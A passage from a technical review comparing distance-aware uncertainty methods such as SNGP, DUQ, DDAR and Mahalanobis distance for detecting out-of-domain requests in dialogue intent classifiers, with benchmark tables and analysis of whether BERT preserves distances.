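where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Gradient descent trains the encoder and the projections. The centres are moving averages of the projected training examples, because earlier networks of this type had been unstable when gradient descent moved the centres as well.

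This loss gives the network no reason to keep unfamiliar inputs away from the centres. DUQ therefore adds a *gradient penalty*:

$$\lambda \left[\, \Bigl\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \Bigr\rVert^2 - 1 \,\right]^2$$

The gradient measures how fast the total output changes when the input changes. The two-sided penalty discourages gradients above 1, which make the network too sensitive to changes in the input, and gradients below 1, which make it not sensitive enough. On the two moons dataset, a one-sided penalty on only large gradients gave much worse uncertainty estimates.

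van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for this speculative, and the penalty doesn't guarantee a lower limit on distances. For instance, the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty, yet it ignores $x_2$ completely. For text there is the further complication that words are discrete, so the penalty would have to apply to the vectors that represent them.

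DUQ can also score an ambiguous request as low as an unfamiliar one. "Sort out my card payment" may lie between the centres of two intents. Because the exponential falls so quickly with distance, its value can be close to zero for both intents, as it would be for a question about football. Training can reduce the problem by moving the two centres closer together, but only if the training data contain many such requests.

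DUQ is slow to train, and training can fail. In the 2021 comparison by van Amersfoort and colleagues, DUQ took 3.5 times as long as an ordinary network, while SNGP and DUE took about as long as the ordinary network. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports that DUQ did not converge on a dataset with 100 classes and attributes this to the yes-or-no loss.

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same difficulty but suggests the gradient penalty as the cause. With careful tuning, training succeeded with the original loss when spectral normalization replaced the penalty, so the penalty is the more likely cause. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) also removes the penalty and uses an encoder whose construction guarantees both Lipschitz limits.

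The class projections add many weights. *probly* uses 512 dimensions per class. With 150 intents and BERT's 768-dimensional output, that would require 59 million weights, over half as many as BERT-base has.

### Prototypes without a Lipschitz constraint

Discriminant distance-aware representation (DDAR) keeps DUQ's output layer but drops the gradient penalty and does not need spectral normalization or residual connections. It inserts a layer of *prototypes*, learned vectors $p_1, \dots, p_m$ that serve as reference points. The layer replaces a representation $z$ with its similarities to the prototypes:

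$$\tilde{h}_i(x) = \exp\bigl(-\cos(z, p_i)\bigr), \qquad \cos(z, p_i) = \frac{z^\top p_i}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert p_i \rVert}$$

A prototype that points the same way as $z$ gives 0.37, one at right angles gives 1, and one that points the opposite way gives 2.72. DUQ's radial basis functions then measure distances between these new vectors and the class centres. The prototypes are not tied to particular intents, so a developer can choose any number of them.

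Two extra losses are supposed to prevent collapse. One encourages each input to draw on several prototypes, and the other is meant to keep the prototypes apart. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* defines the second loss as minus the sum of the cosine similarities between prototypes, but minimising this would pull them together. The formula probably has a sign error, since the older method it adapts, from *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty*, uses minus the sum of the distances between prototypes, and minimising that does push them apart.

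The DDAR paper says its prototype layer preserves distances, but its proposition gives only an upper limit on how much the layer can stretch them. A layer that mapped every input to the same point would satisfy that limit. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so the layer gives $z$ and $2z$ the same output. The layer comes after the encoder, so it cannot undo feature collapse in the encoder. Any protection against it must therefore come from the extra losses' effect on training, which the theory doesn't establish.

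The older method instead gets its uncertainty from a small additional network, trained on the prototype similarities to predict the classifier's loss. This estimates the chance of an error directly, but the network learns from errors on in-domain examples, and nothing in its design makes the estimate grow with distance.

### Boundaries around clusters of sentence embeddings

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, separate detection from intent classification entirely. Their detector uses MiniLM, a small pretrained encoder with 22 million weights, to turn each utterance into a *sentence embedding*, a vector of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They do not train MiniLM on the intents, which keeps intent training from collapsing its representations but also means the encoder never learns which differences between utterances matter for the assistant's task.

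Utterances with the same intent can differ greatly in wording, so the method uses k-means to split each intent into clusters, two per intent in the experiments. For each cluster, it computes the distances from the training utterances to the cluster centre and sets a radius:

$$r = \text{mean distance} + \lambda \times \text{standard deviation of the distances}$$

The distance is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that scales each of the 384 numbers by its own variance within the cluster and ignores correlations between them. The score for a new utterance with embedding $e$ is its smallest distance relative to a cluster's radius:

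$$s(x) = \min_{j} \frac{d(e, c_j)}{r_j}$$

where $c_j$ and $r_j$ are the centre and radius of cluster $j$. The detector accepts the utterance if the score is at most 1. For example, if the distances in a cluster have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives a radius of 21. An utterance at a distance of 23.1 from that centre has a ratio of 1.1, so the detector rejects it unless it falls inside another cluster.

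The choice of $\lambda$ sets the balance between false alarms and missed detections. Xu and colleagues use 0.5 for CLINC150. At that value, if the distances in a cluster roughly follow a normal distribution, about 31% of its training utterances lie outside its radius, though some will be inside a neighbouring cluster's radius. With a $\lambda$ of 1, which they use for two other datasets, about 16% lie outside.

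For CLINC150, the detector stores 300 centres with their variances and radii, which take less than a megabyte. Adding an intent only requires computing its clusters. Only accepted utterances pass through two more language models. One picks a broad domain, such as banking, and the other picks the intent within it.

### Comparison

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that DUQ and DDU both require changes to the model. DDU's change is much smaller, since it adds a constraint to the weights, while DUQ replaces the output layer and the loss. Gillis and Trappenberg group DUQ, DDU and DUE as methods that compute their predictions with a formula in a single pass, although DUE samples logits to obtain class probabilities.

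The storage figures below assume 150 intents, representations of 768 numbers and, for nearest neighbours, the training set of CLINC150.

| Method | What it measures | Where | Cost | Does the score change the predicted probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | Variance of the logits | Random cosine features of the representation | Retraining; 17 MB | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance | Scaled distance to the nearest class centre | Representation of a finished classifier | No retraining; under 3 MB | No |
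| Relative Mahalanobis distance | The same, minus the distance to the training data as a whole | Representation of a finished classifier | No retraining; about 5 MB | No |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the $k$-th nearest training example | Representation divided by its length | No retraining; 46 MB and a search | No |
| DDU | Density under one Gaussian per class | Representation trained with spectral normalization | Retraining; 354 MB | No |
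| DUE | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Gaussian process on a representation trained with spectral normalization | Retraining; about 14 MB with 150 inducing points | Yes |
| DUQ | Closeness to the nearest learned centre | A separate projection for each class | Retraining, 3.5 times as slow; 236 MB with 512 dimensions per class | Closeness values replace the probabilities |
| DDAR | Closeness to the nearest learned centre | Similarities to learned prototypes | Retraining with two extra losses; size depends on the number of prototypes | Closeness values replace the probabilities |
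| Multi-cluster boundaries | Distance to a cluster centre, relative to its radius | Embeddings from an encoder not trained on the intents | No encoder training; under 1 MB plus a second encoder | No |

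## How well do distance-aware models detect out-of-domain requests?

On CLINC150, the best distance-aware methods assign higher uncertainty to an out-of-domain utterance than to an in-domain one about 97% to 98% of the time. For softmax confidence, the figure is 90% to 97%, depending on the encoder and its training. Much of the improvement since 2019 therefore comes from better encoders. A simple distance score on an ordinary classifier performs about as well as SNGP.

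The table lists results for models trained on all 150 intents without any out-of-domain examples. The DDAR figures come from *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*. Among the other results, Podolskiy and colleagues measured Mahalanobis distance and every method that used an encoder other than BERT-base. Liu and colleagues measured the remaining methods, including SNGP and DUQ, on BERT-base. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

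| Encoder | Method | AUROC | AUPR | In-domain accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Softmax confidence | 0.915 | 0.667 | – | – |
| Convolutional network | Softmax confidence | 0.941 ± 0.006 | 0.808 | – | – |
| Convolutional network | Mahalanobis distance | 0.952 ± 0.002 | 0.762 | – | – |
| BERT-base | Plain softmax network | 0.897 ± 0.01 | 0.757 | 96.5% | 0.024 |
| BERT-base | Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 0.938 ± 0.01 | 0.799 | 96.1% | 0.021 |
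| BERT-base | Deep ensemble of ten | 0.964 ± 0.01 | 0.862 | 97.5% | 0.013 |
| BERT-base | DUQ | 0.917 ± 0.01 | 0.806 | 96.0% | 0.059 |
| BERT-base | SNGP | 0.969 ± 0.01 | 0.880 | 96.6% | 0.014 |
| BERT-base | Ensemble of SNGPs | 0.973 ± 0.02 | 0.910 | 97.4% | 0.009 |
| BERT-base | Mahalanobis distance | 0.973 ± 0.001 | 0.886 | – | – |
| BERT | DDAR, 64 prototypes | 0.961 ± 0.02 | – | 96.3% | 0.017 |
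| BERT | DDAR, 256 prototypes | 0.969 ± 0.01 | – | 97.5% | 0.014 |
| RoBERTa | Softmax confidence | 0.971 ± 0.006 | 0.912 | – | – |
| RoBERTa | Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 ± 0.001 | 0.945 | – | – |

### The original SNGP experiment

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the plain network ranked about 10% of utterance pairs in the wrong order. Monte Carlo dropout reduced this to 6.2%, a deep ensemble to 3.6%, and SNGP to 3.1%.

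SNGP detected out-of-domain requests at least as well as the ensemble of ten networks. The AUROC difference between them, 0.005, is smaller than the variation between runs, but the AUPR difference of 0.018 is more convincing because each method's spread was only 0.01. The ensemble identified intents more accurately, at 97.5% against 96.6%, or about 40 fewer mistakes on the 4,500 in-domain test utterances.

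Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and detection. The dialogue results support this, but on images SNGP scores below the ensemble when the in-domain and out-of-domain datasets are similar. With CIFAR-10 as in-domain data and CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs, as out-of-domain data, Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.914 for the ensemble and 0.902 for SNGP. With the datasets reversed, the ensemble scores 0.814 and SNGP scores 0.798.

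Ensembling SNGPs raised AUPR on CLINC150 from 0.880 to 0.910 and gave the lowest calibration error in the experiment.

The other single-network methods did worse than SNGP. DUQ had an AUROC of 0.917 and the highest calibration error among the methods in the table. Networks with only one of SNGP's two changes also detected out-of-domain requests less well than the full method. Liu and colleagues also tested a network with a Gaussian process layer and Monte Carlo dropout but no spectral normalization, and its AUPR was 0.803, even with ten passes per utterance.

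These results are no more certain than they were in 2020. In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues repeat the earlier figures exactly for single networks, dropout and the deep ensemble, and add only the ensemble of SNGPs. They also revise SNGP, so the repeated figures probably describe the older version.

The plain BERT baseline also looks weak. Its AUROC of 0.897 is below the 0.915 that Podolskiy and colleagues obtained from word counts, which ignore word order. This is possibly because Liu and colleagues trained plain BERT for 150 epochs but SNGP for 40. Long training tends to push softmax probabilities towards 0 and 1, which can make confidence less useful for detection. The gap of 0.072 between SNGP and plain BERT may therefore overstate what SNGP would add to a well-tuned classifier.

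### Calibration on CLINC150

Calibration error was almost the same for SNGP (0.014) and the deep ensemble (0.013), and higher for plain BERT (0.024). Log loss differed more, falling from 3.559 for plain BERT to 1.218 for SNGP and 1.062 for the ensemble. Classifiers with 96% intent accuracy normally have a log loss well below 1, so these figures almost certainly include out-of-domain utterances, for which every intent is wrong.

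Liu and colleagues say the calibration errors cover in-domain and out-of-domain utterances together, but this is hard to reconcile with the numbers. On the standard test set, plain BERT would be right 79% of the time. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, so an ECE of 0.024 would require an average confidence of at most 81.4%.

The ECE figures may cover only in-domain utterances. If they also covered out-of-domain utterances, and the network's average confidence on in-domain utterances were close to its accuracy of 96.5%, its average confidence on out-of-domain utterances could be no more than 13%, which would be surprisingly low for the weakest BERT detector in the table. If the figures are in-domain only, they show how far to trust a prediction on a supported request, but not whether confidence falls on an unsupported one.

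### How much comes from the encoder?

Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary classifiers and tuned their settings on in-domain validation data. They scored the same kinds of model with softmax confidence and with Mahalanobis distance. On BERT-base, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.973. They concluded that it was better than SNGP by comparing this result with SNGP's 0.969 ± 0.01, which they copied from the 2020 paper.

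The difference is too small to support that conclusion, especially because the two groups trained their networks separately. They also report different sizes for CLINC150, so their AUPR figures may not be comparable. But the result shows that a network can match SNGP's published score without spectral normalization or a Gaussian process layer.

With Mahalanobis distance, replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa raised AUROC from 0.973 to 0.984 and reduced the number of pairs of in-domain and out-of-domain requests ranked in the wrong order by 41%. With RoBERTa, replacing softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance raised AUROC from 0.971 to 0.984 and reduced that number by 45%. Changing the encoder and changing the score improved AUROC about equally, but changing the encoder raised AUPR more, by 0.059 against 0.033.

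This comparison omits softmax confidence on BERT-base, and the figure of 0.897 from Liu and colleagues is a poor substitute because the training differed. It is also unclear whether RoBERTa was the base or the large version, so some of the encoder's contribution may come from its size. In a separate comparison on CLINC150, Podolskiy and colleagues found that larger transformers detected out-of-domain requests better.

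Results with older encoders confirm that a distance score needs a good representation. With a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words, Mahalanobis distance raised AUROC slightly but lowered AUPR from 0.808 to 0.762. It ordered more pairs of in-domain and out-of-domain utterances correctly, but placed more in-domain utterances among those ranked most likely to be out-of-domain. With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance improved both measures.

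Podolskiy and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa detects out-of-domain requests better than BERT because it was pretrained on a larger and more varied body of text. Fine-tuning on the intents also consistently improved detection.

Euclidean distance did much worse than Mahalanobis distance. The distance to the centre of all the training data, which ignores the intents, did nearly as well as the distance to the nearest intent, and its performance dropped less when there was less training data. This casts doubt on using relative Mahalanobis distance for intent classifiers, because that method subtracts a similar overall distance and might remove much of the useful signal.

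Mahalanobis distance has two practical advantages over softmax confidence. First, its performance varies less between training runs. With RoBERTa, AUROC had a spread of 0.001 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.006 for softmax confidence, so a developer who trains only one model can better predict how well it will detect out-of-domain requests. Second, Podolskiy and colleagues found that distillation, the training of a small network to imitate a larger one, reduced the performance of softmax confidence but not that of Mahalanobis distance.

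Small differences in AUROC can matter in practice. With thresholds set to catch 95% of out-of-domain utterances on CLINC150, RoBERTa with softmax confidence wrongly rejected 11.6% of in-domain ones, and BERT-base with Mahalanobis distance rejected 10.9%. The best of the three, RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance, still rejected 6.8%, or about one valid request in fifteen.

### ROSTD and SNIPS

Podolskiy and colleagues ran the same comparison on the other two datasets. Each cell shows AUROC, followed by the share of in-domain utterances the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of out-of-domain ones.

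| Dataset | Convolutional network, softmax | Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | RoBERTa, softmax | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 0.952; 22.2% | 0.981; 7.6% | 0.993; 2.2% | 0.998; 0.5% |
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 0.970; 19.8% | 0.990; 4.5% | 0.992; 0.6% | 0.998; 0.2% |
| SNIPS, some intents held out | 0.937; 24.4% | 0.871; 49.3% | 0.953; 25.5% | 0.976; 12.3% |

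RoBERTa is nearly perfect on ROSTD with either score, so the dataset can no longer show much difference between good methods. Replacing an LSTM, a small recurrent network, with RoBERTa raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.737 to 0.993.

Results on ROSTD also show that softmax confidence doesn't distinguish ambiguity between intents from unfamiliarity. When Podolskiy and colleagues merged the 12 intents into three broad ones, the AUROC of the word-count classifier rose from 0.942 to 0.980, although the utterances stayed the same. With 12 intents, a classifier may split its probability between two kinds of alarm request and look uncertain about an ordinary utterance, but the broad intents put both kinds in the same class. RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance scored 0.998 with either set of labels.

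On SNIPS, RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance again did best, but its results varied widely with the choice of held-out intents. It wrongly rejected 12.3% of utterances, with a spread of 10.3 percentage points, compared with 25.5% and a spread of 22.3 points for softmax confidence. With the convolutional network, switching to Mahalanobis distance raised the wrongly rejected share from 24.4% to 49.3%, so a distance score can make detection much worse when the representation is poor.

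Neither Liu and colleagues nor Podolskiy and colleagues ran SNGP on these two datasets.

### An independent test on Korean requests

In *Improving Dialogue Intent Classification Performance with Uncertainty Quantification based OOD Detection*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested SNGP with KorBERT, a Korean version of BERT. They trained it on 2,789 in-domain sentences, mostly frequently asked questions to a dialogue system. They grouped 162 detailed intents into seven broad ones and added an eighth class for garbled output from speech recognition. The test set had 362 in-domain sentences and 1,239 out-of-domain sentences from collections of factual questions.

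| Method | AUROC | AUPR | In-domain wrongly rejected at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.891 | 0.954 | 33.4% |
| Softmax with a temperature of 8 | 0.897 | 0.959 | 33.4% |
| SNGP | 0.909 | 0.963 | 29.3% |

The AUPR figures are high partly because out-of-domain sentences make up 77% of this test set.

Shin and colleagues describe the last column as the share of out-of-domain sentences wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of in-domain ones. But every value they report for this measure corresponds to a whole number of sentences out of 362, the size of the in-domain test set (33.4% is 121 sentences and 29.3% is 106), and not out of the 1,239 out-of-domain sentences. They must have measured the share of in-domain sentences wrongly rejected instead.

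SNGP's AUROC gain of 0.017 is much smaller than the 0.072 in the original experiment. Shin and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, and with only 362 in-domain test sentences, part of the difference could be chance. They also describe replacing the output layer but do not mention spectral normalization, so their experiment may test only half of SNGP.

SNGP's advantage was clearer when the system had to accept or reject each sentence. Shin and colleagues set the threshold on validation data whose out-of-domain sentences came from yet another source, as a developer would have to in practice. SNGP handled 90.6% of all test sentences correctly, compared with 85.8% for softmax confidence. Rejecting everything would have scored 77.4%. Before any rejection, both methods classified 92.5% of in-domain sentences correctly, so the difference came from the uncertainty score.

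Shin and colleagues also added 8,000 out-of-domain sentences to the training data. These came from casual conversation and did not resemble the out-of-domain test sentences, but they still raised AUROC to 0.911 for softmax confidence and 0.939 for SNGP. However, in-domain accuracy fell from 92.5% to 85.4% for the softmax network and 87.3% for SNGP, probably because the training data contained nearly three times as many out-of-domain as in-domain sentences and the classifiers therefore chose the out-of-domain label too often.

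### Newer methods

DDAR with 256 prototypes has the same AUROC on CLINC150 as SNGP, 0.969. The DDAR paper reuses the baseline figures that Liu and colleagues published, including the spreads, so it is not a new test of SNGP. DDAR's intent accuracy is 97.5% with 256 prototypes, equal to that of the ten-network ensemble, but 96.3% with 64. The paper does not explain why more prototypes should improve a single network's accuracy that much.

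Whether DDAR outperforms SNGP on images also depends on which SNGP result one uses. With CIFAR-10 as in-domain data and house numbers as out-of-domain data, the DDAR paper reports an AUROC of 0.949 for DDAR and 0.940 for SNGP. Liu and colleagues reported 0.960 for SNGP in 2022.

SIKA-GP, the fast Gaussian process layer from May 2026, has a much lower AUROC on CLINC150. Zhao and colleagues report 0.859 with DistilBERT, compared with 0.841 and 0.849 for two slower Gaussian process layers. All three had an in-domain accuracy of about 95%. The layers share an encoder and a scoring rule, so their ranking is informative, but without a softmax baseline we can't tell whether any of them improves on an ordinary classifier.

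The figure of 0.859 is not comparable with those in the first table, because Zhao and colleagues must have used a different test set or scoring method. They also report an AUPR of about 0.02 and treat lower values as better, but even the worst possible ranking would give an AUPR of about 0.10 on the standard test set. They report an accuracy of 88% on the test with out-of-domain requests, but a classifier without a reject option could not exceed 82% on the standard test set, where 18% of the utterances have no correct intent.

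In July 2026, Xu and colleagues evaluated multi-cluster boundaries with a different procedure. They treated 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and the rest as out-of-domain. They used their own data split and chose the boundary width using some out-of-domain examples. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one fixed threshold, instead of AUROC. The table compares their method with DA-ADB, an earlier method that learns a boundary around each intent.

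| Share of CLINC150 intents known | Out-of-domain F1, multi-cluster | Out-of-domain F1, DA-ADB | Known-intent F1, multi-cluster | Known-intent F1, DA-ADB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.0 | 93.2 | 71.8 | 79.6 |
| 50% | 92.0 | 90.1 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| 75% | 87.1 | 86.0 | 66.3 | 88.4 |

Multi-cluster boundaries raised detection scores by 1 to 2 points but lowered scores on the known intents by 6 to 22 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this loss to the small language models that classify the accepted utterances, and suggest replacing those models. A better classifier could recover some of the loss, but not the part that comes from the detector rejecting valid requests.

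Detection F1 falls from the top row to the bottom, which Xu and colleagues attribute to greater overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests. Another likely cause is the changing share of out-of-domain utterances. When 25% of the intents are known, about three-quarters of the test utterances are out-of-domain, and a system that rejects everything gets an F1 of about 86. With 75% known, the same system would get about 40. Softmax confidence scored 59.3 in the 25% setting, worse than rejecting everything, which suggests a badly chosen threshold more than a useless confidence score.

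The encoder had a large effect here too. When Xu and colleagues replaced MiniLM in the detector with SmolLM, a language model six times its size, detection F1 in the 75% setting fell from 87.1 to 71.8. MiniLM's sentence embeddings probably suit a distance-based detector better than the representations of a larger model trained to predict the next word.

Another comparison in the same paper raises doubts about the small gain over DA-ADB. The detector used MiniLM throughout, and only the models that classify accepted utterances changed. Those models cannot reject anything, so detection F1 should have stayed the same, but it fell by 0.9 points with 25% of the intents known, 1.3 points with 50% and 6.1 points with 75%. In the 75% setting, this unexplained drop is several times as large as the method's lead.

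## Do transformers preserve distance, and does that explain the results?

SNGP's theory assumes an encoder that roughly preserves distances between inputs. The theorem supporting this assumption does not cover BERT, even when BERT's last layer is normalized. SNGP still detects out-of-domain requests well on CLINC150. The best-supported explanation is that pretraining already separates most out-of-domain utterances from the supported intents, and the Gaussian process layer uses that separation. Spectral normalization also helped in the dialogue experiment, but probably not for the reason the theory gives.

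### What the theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues justify spectral normalization with a proposition that each residual block multiplies distances by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the most that the block's learned branch can stretch a distance. The proposition holds for $\alpha$ up to 1 and requires the encoder's input and output to have the same number of dimensions. At $\alpha = 1$ the lower limit is useless, because the branch can compute $-x$, which makes the block map every input to zero.

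With $\alpha = 0.95$ and 12 blocks, the upper limit of 3,000 is about $10^{19}$ times the lower one, so the proposition guarantees that the encoder preserves the order of two distances only if one is more than $10^{19}$ times the other. For the limits to be within a factor of ten of each other, $\alpha$ would have to be slightly below 0.1, and each block could then do little more than copy its input.

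The lower limit describes an extreme case in which every branch cancels 95% of the difference between the same two inputs. A branch can also add a change at right angles to the difference, which increases the distance by a factor of up to $\sqrt{1 + 0.95^2}$, or 1.38. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so a branch rarely cancels a difference by accident. This gives residual networks some resistance to feature collapse even without a limit on their weights. But training can make the branches cancel differences, because moving utterances with the same intent closer together helps classification.

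The proposition does not cover Liu and colleagues' image classifiers, which used a spectral norm bound of 6, or their classifier for bacterial DNA. The DNA classifier used a bound of 10 and had no residual blocks, only a convolutional layer, a pooling step and a dense layer.

### Why the theorem does not cover BERT

BERT-base has twelve layers, each with two residual branches. One branch performs attention and the other is a small feed-forward network.

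Attention is the main obstacle to preserving distance. For each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a weighted average of vectors derived from all the tokens in the utterance. The weights come from a softmax over dot products between tokens, so attention multiplies its inputs by one another.

For example, suppose an utterance has three tokens, represented by the numbers 0, 10 and −10, and all the learned weights equal 1. The product of the first token with every token is 0, so all three get the same attention weight, and the first token's output is their average, 0. If the first token changes to 0.01, its products with the other two become 0.1 and −0.1. The attention weights shift towards the token at 10, and the output rises to 0.67.

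In this example, attention stretches a difference of 0.01 by a factor of 67. With the other tokens at 100 and −100, the factor is about 5,800, and it keeps growing as they move further apart. Dot-product attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalization cannot fix this, because it constrains only the weights and the stretch also depends on the tokens.

After each residual connection, BERT applies *layer normalization*, which rescales every token's vector to a standard mean and spread. This stops the vectors from growing indefinitely, so the stretch stays finite in practice, but nothing keeps it below 1. Layer normalization also removes the lower limit on distances. A vector and its double have the same normalized form, so two inputs that a residual connection has kept apart can still merge at this step.

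Even the feed-forward branch would narrowly miss the condition. Between its two weight matrices is a GELU activation function, whose slope reaches 1.13. With a bound of 0.95 on each matrix, the limit on the branch's stretch is 0.95 × 1.13 × 0.95, or 1.02.

After the last layer, the classifier keeps only the vector of the special token at the start of the utterance. For an utterance of 32 tokens, this reduces 24,576 numbers to 768, whereas the proposition requires equal dimensions.

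Liu and colleagues normalized only the pooler, the dense layer that processes this vector. The pooler computes $\tanh(\mathbf{W}x + \mathbf{b})$ and has no skip connection. With a bound of 0.95 on $\mathbf{W}$, it shrinks every distance by at least 5%, and nothing limits how much further it can shrink them. A matrix of zeros would satisfy the bound and give every utterance the same representation.

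Liu and colleagues left the other layers unchanged because they found that pretraining had already made BERT good at preserving distances. During pretraining, BERT learned to predict hidden words from their context, which requires information about wording and meaning that an intent classifier could ignore. The argument is plausible, but they do not support it with measured distances. Fine-tuning could also undo some of the benefit, since it updates the encoder for 40 epochs with a loss that rewards only separating intents.

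### Testing the two changes separately

Liu and colleagues tested each of SNGP's changes separately on CLINC150:

| Version of BERT-base | AUROC | AUPR | In-domain accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.897 ± 0.01 | 0.757 ± 0.02 | 96.5% | 3.559 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.922 ± 0.02 | 0.733 ± 0.01 | 95.4% | 3.565 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.941 ± 0.01 | 0.831 ± 0.01 | 95.9% | 3.594 |
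| Both (SNGP) | 0.969 ± 0.01 | 0.880 ± 0.01 | 96.6% | 1.218 |

The Gaussian process layer alone produced most of the improvement, raising AUROC by 0.044 and AUPR by 0.074. Normalization alone raised AUROC by 0.025 but lowered AUPR and reduced intent accuracy by about one percentage point.

Adding normalization to the Gaussian process raised AUROC by a further 0.028 and AUPR by 0.049, both more than the variation between runs. These gains fit the theory's prediction that the two changes work best together, because an ordinary last layer makes little use of distance from the training data even if the encoder preserves it.

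However, the same gains are hard to reconcile with the reason for normalizing only the pooler. If the pretrained encoder already preserved distances well enough, the Gaussian process should have gained little from normalization. The pooler may be where distance information is lost, but normalization only limits how much the pooler can stretch distances, so it cannot directly prevent that loss.

The bound might work indirectly by keeping the inputs to the pooler's tanh out of its flat regions. Tanh rises by 0.76 as its input goes from 0 to 1, but by less than 0.0001 as its input goes from 5 to 6. Large weights can push inputs into the flat regions, where different utterances produce almost identical outputs. Smaller weights would preserve more of the differences. Comparing the tanh inputs with and without the bound would test this idea.

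Differences in training may also explain part of the gain. Neither of SNGP's two changes to BERT lowered the log loss alone, but together they cut it by about two-thirds. SNGP trained for 40 epochs and plain BERT for 150, and SNGP used half the learning rate. If the versions with only one change used plain BERT's settings, some of the apparent benefit of combining the changes comes from the shorter training and lower learning rate.

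The experiments on other data give a different picture of normalization. The table shows AUROC for each version, with the in-domain data named first.

| Test | Plain | Normalization only | Gaussian process only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
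| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Known against unknown bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

On images, normalization alone made almost no difference. With house numbers as the out-of-domain inputs, adding it to the Gaussian process slightly lowered AUROC for CIFAR-10 and raised it for CIFAR-100. Both changes are within the variation between runs, but the same pattern appeared when Liu and colleagues added Monte Carlo dropout, ensembling or data augmentation. Across all four settings, normalization lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.007 for CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.010 to 0.015 for CIFAR-100. Their statement that the full method consistently gives the best detection is therefore wrong for CIFAR-10.

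Normalization alone helped with BERT and the DNA classifier, where the normalized layers have no skip connections. It did not help the image classifiers, whose residual blocks at least have the form the proposition describes. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the proposition explained the benefit.

For the DNA classifier, normalization alone also raised accuracy from 84.4% to 85.6% and reduced the calibration error from 0.049 to 0.025. Normalization may simply have reduced overfitting, as other limits on a network's weights can do.

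### Does a stronger constraint help?

If these methods worked because they preserve distances, a stronger constraint should improve their uncertainty estimates, at least until it harms accuracy. Postels, Segu and colleagues tested this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), using networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained each method at several constraint strengths, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees in 20-degree steps. Their score measures how well ranking predictions by uncertainty separates the wrong ones from the correct ones. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

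The table shows the rank correlation between constraint strength and this score. MIR, the only method without a distance constraint, trains the network to reconstruct its input from its representation.

| Method | Constraint | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MIR | Reconstruction of the input | 0.96 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | 0.61 |
| DDU | Spectral normalization | −0.43 |
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 |

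Only MIR improved clearly as its constraint became stronger. For DUQ, a stronger penalty went with worse uncertainty estimates.

The signs for SNGP and DDU are hard to interpret because a smaller setting means a stronger constraint for both, and Postels and colleagues do not make clear whether they reversed the sign to account for this. If they did not, SNGP's estimates improved as its constraint weakened. Either way, the same type of constraint had opposite effects in the two methods. Detection of unfamiliar images, such as pictures of clothing, also did not clearly depend on the strength of the distance constraints.

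The test has two weaknesses. First, the networks were plain stacks of three hidden layers, but spectral normalization needs residual connections to provide a lower limit on distances. The results are therefore weak evidence about residual image classifiers, though they are relevant to BERT's pooler, which has no skip connection either. Second, rotating a digit doesn't always make it unfamiliar. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so a distance-aware network should be confident that it is a 9, but the test counts that answer as an error.

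When Postels and colleagues chose the weight of DUQ's penalty by validation loss, the best weight was zero. The validation data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so this does not show that the penalty is useless for detection. But a developer who tunes DUQ in the usual way, on in-domain data only, may remove the penalty, which is supposed to prevent collapse.

Postels and colleagues suggest that distance constraints have little effect because they rely on Euclidean distance between inputs, which means little for images. This challenges Liu and colleagues' 2020 claim that the bi-Lipschitz condition usually leads a network to preserve differences in meaning rather than differences between pixels.

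*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* tests residual networks more fairly by comparing image classifiers with no constraint, with residual connections alone, and with residual connections plus a Lipschitz limit. It tests both DUE and the *natural posterior network* (NatPN), which estimates how densely the training data fill the region around a representation. The paper attributes most of the reduction in feature collapse to the residual connections. Residual connections and the Lipschitz limit together improved detection on digits and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on images of tissue samples.

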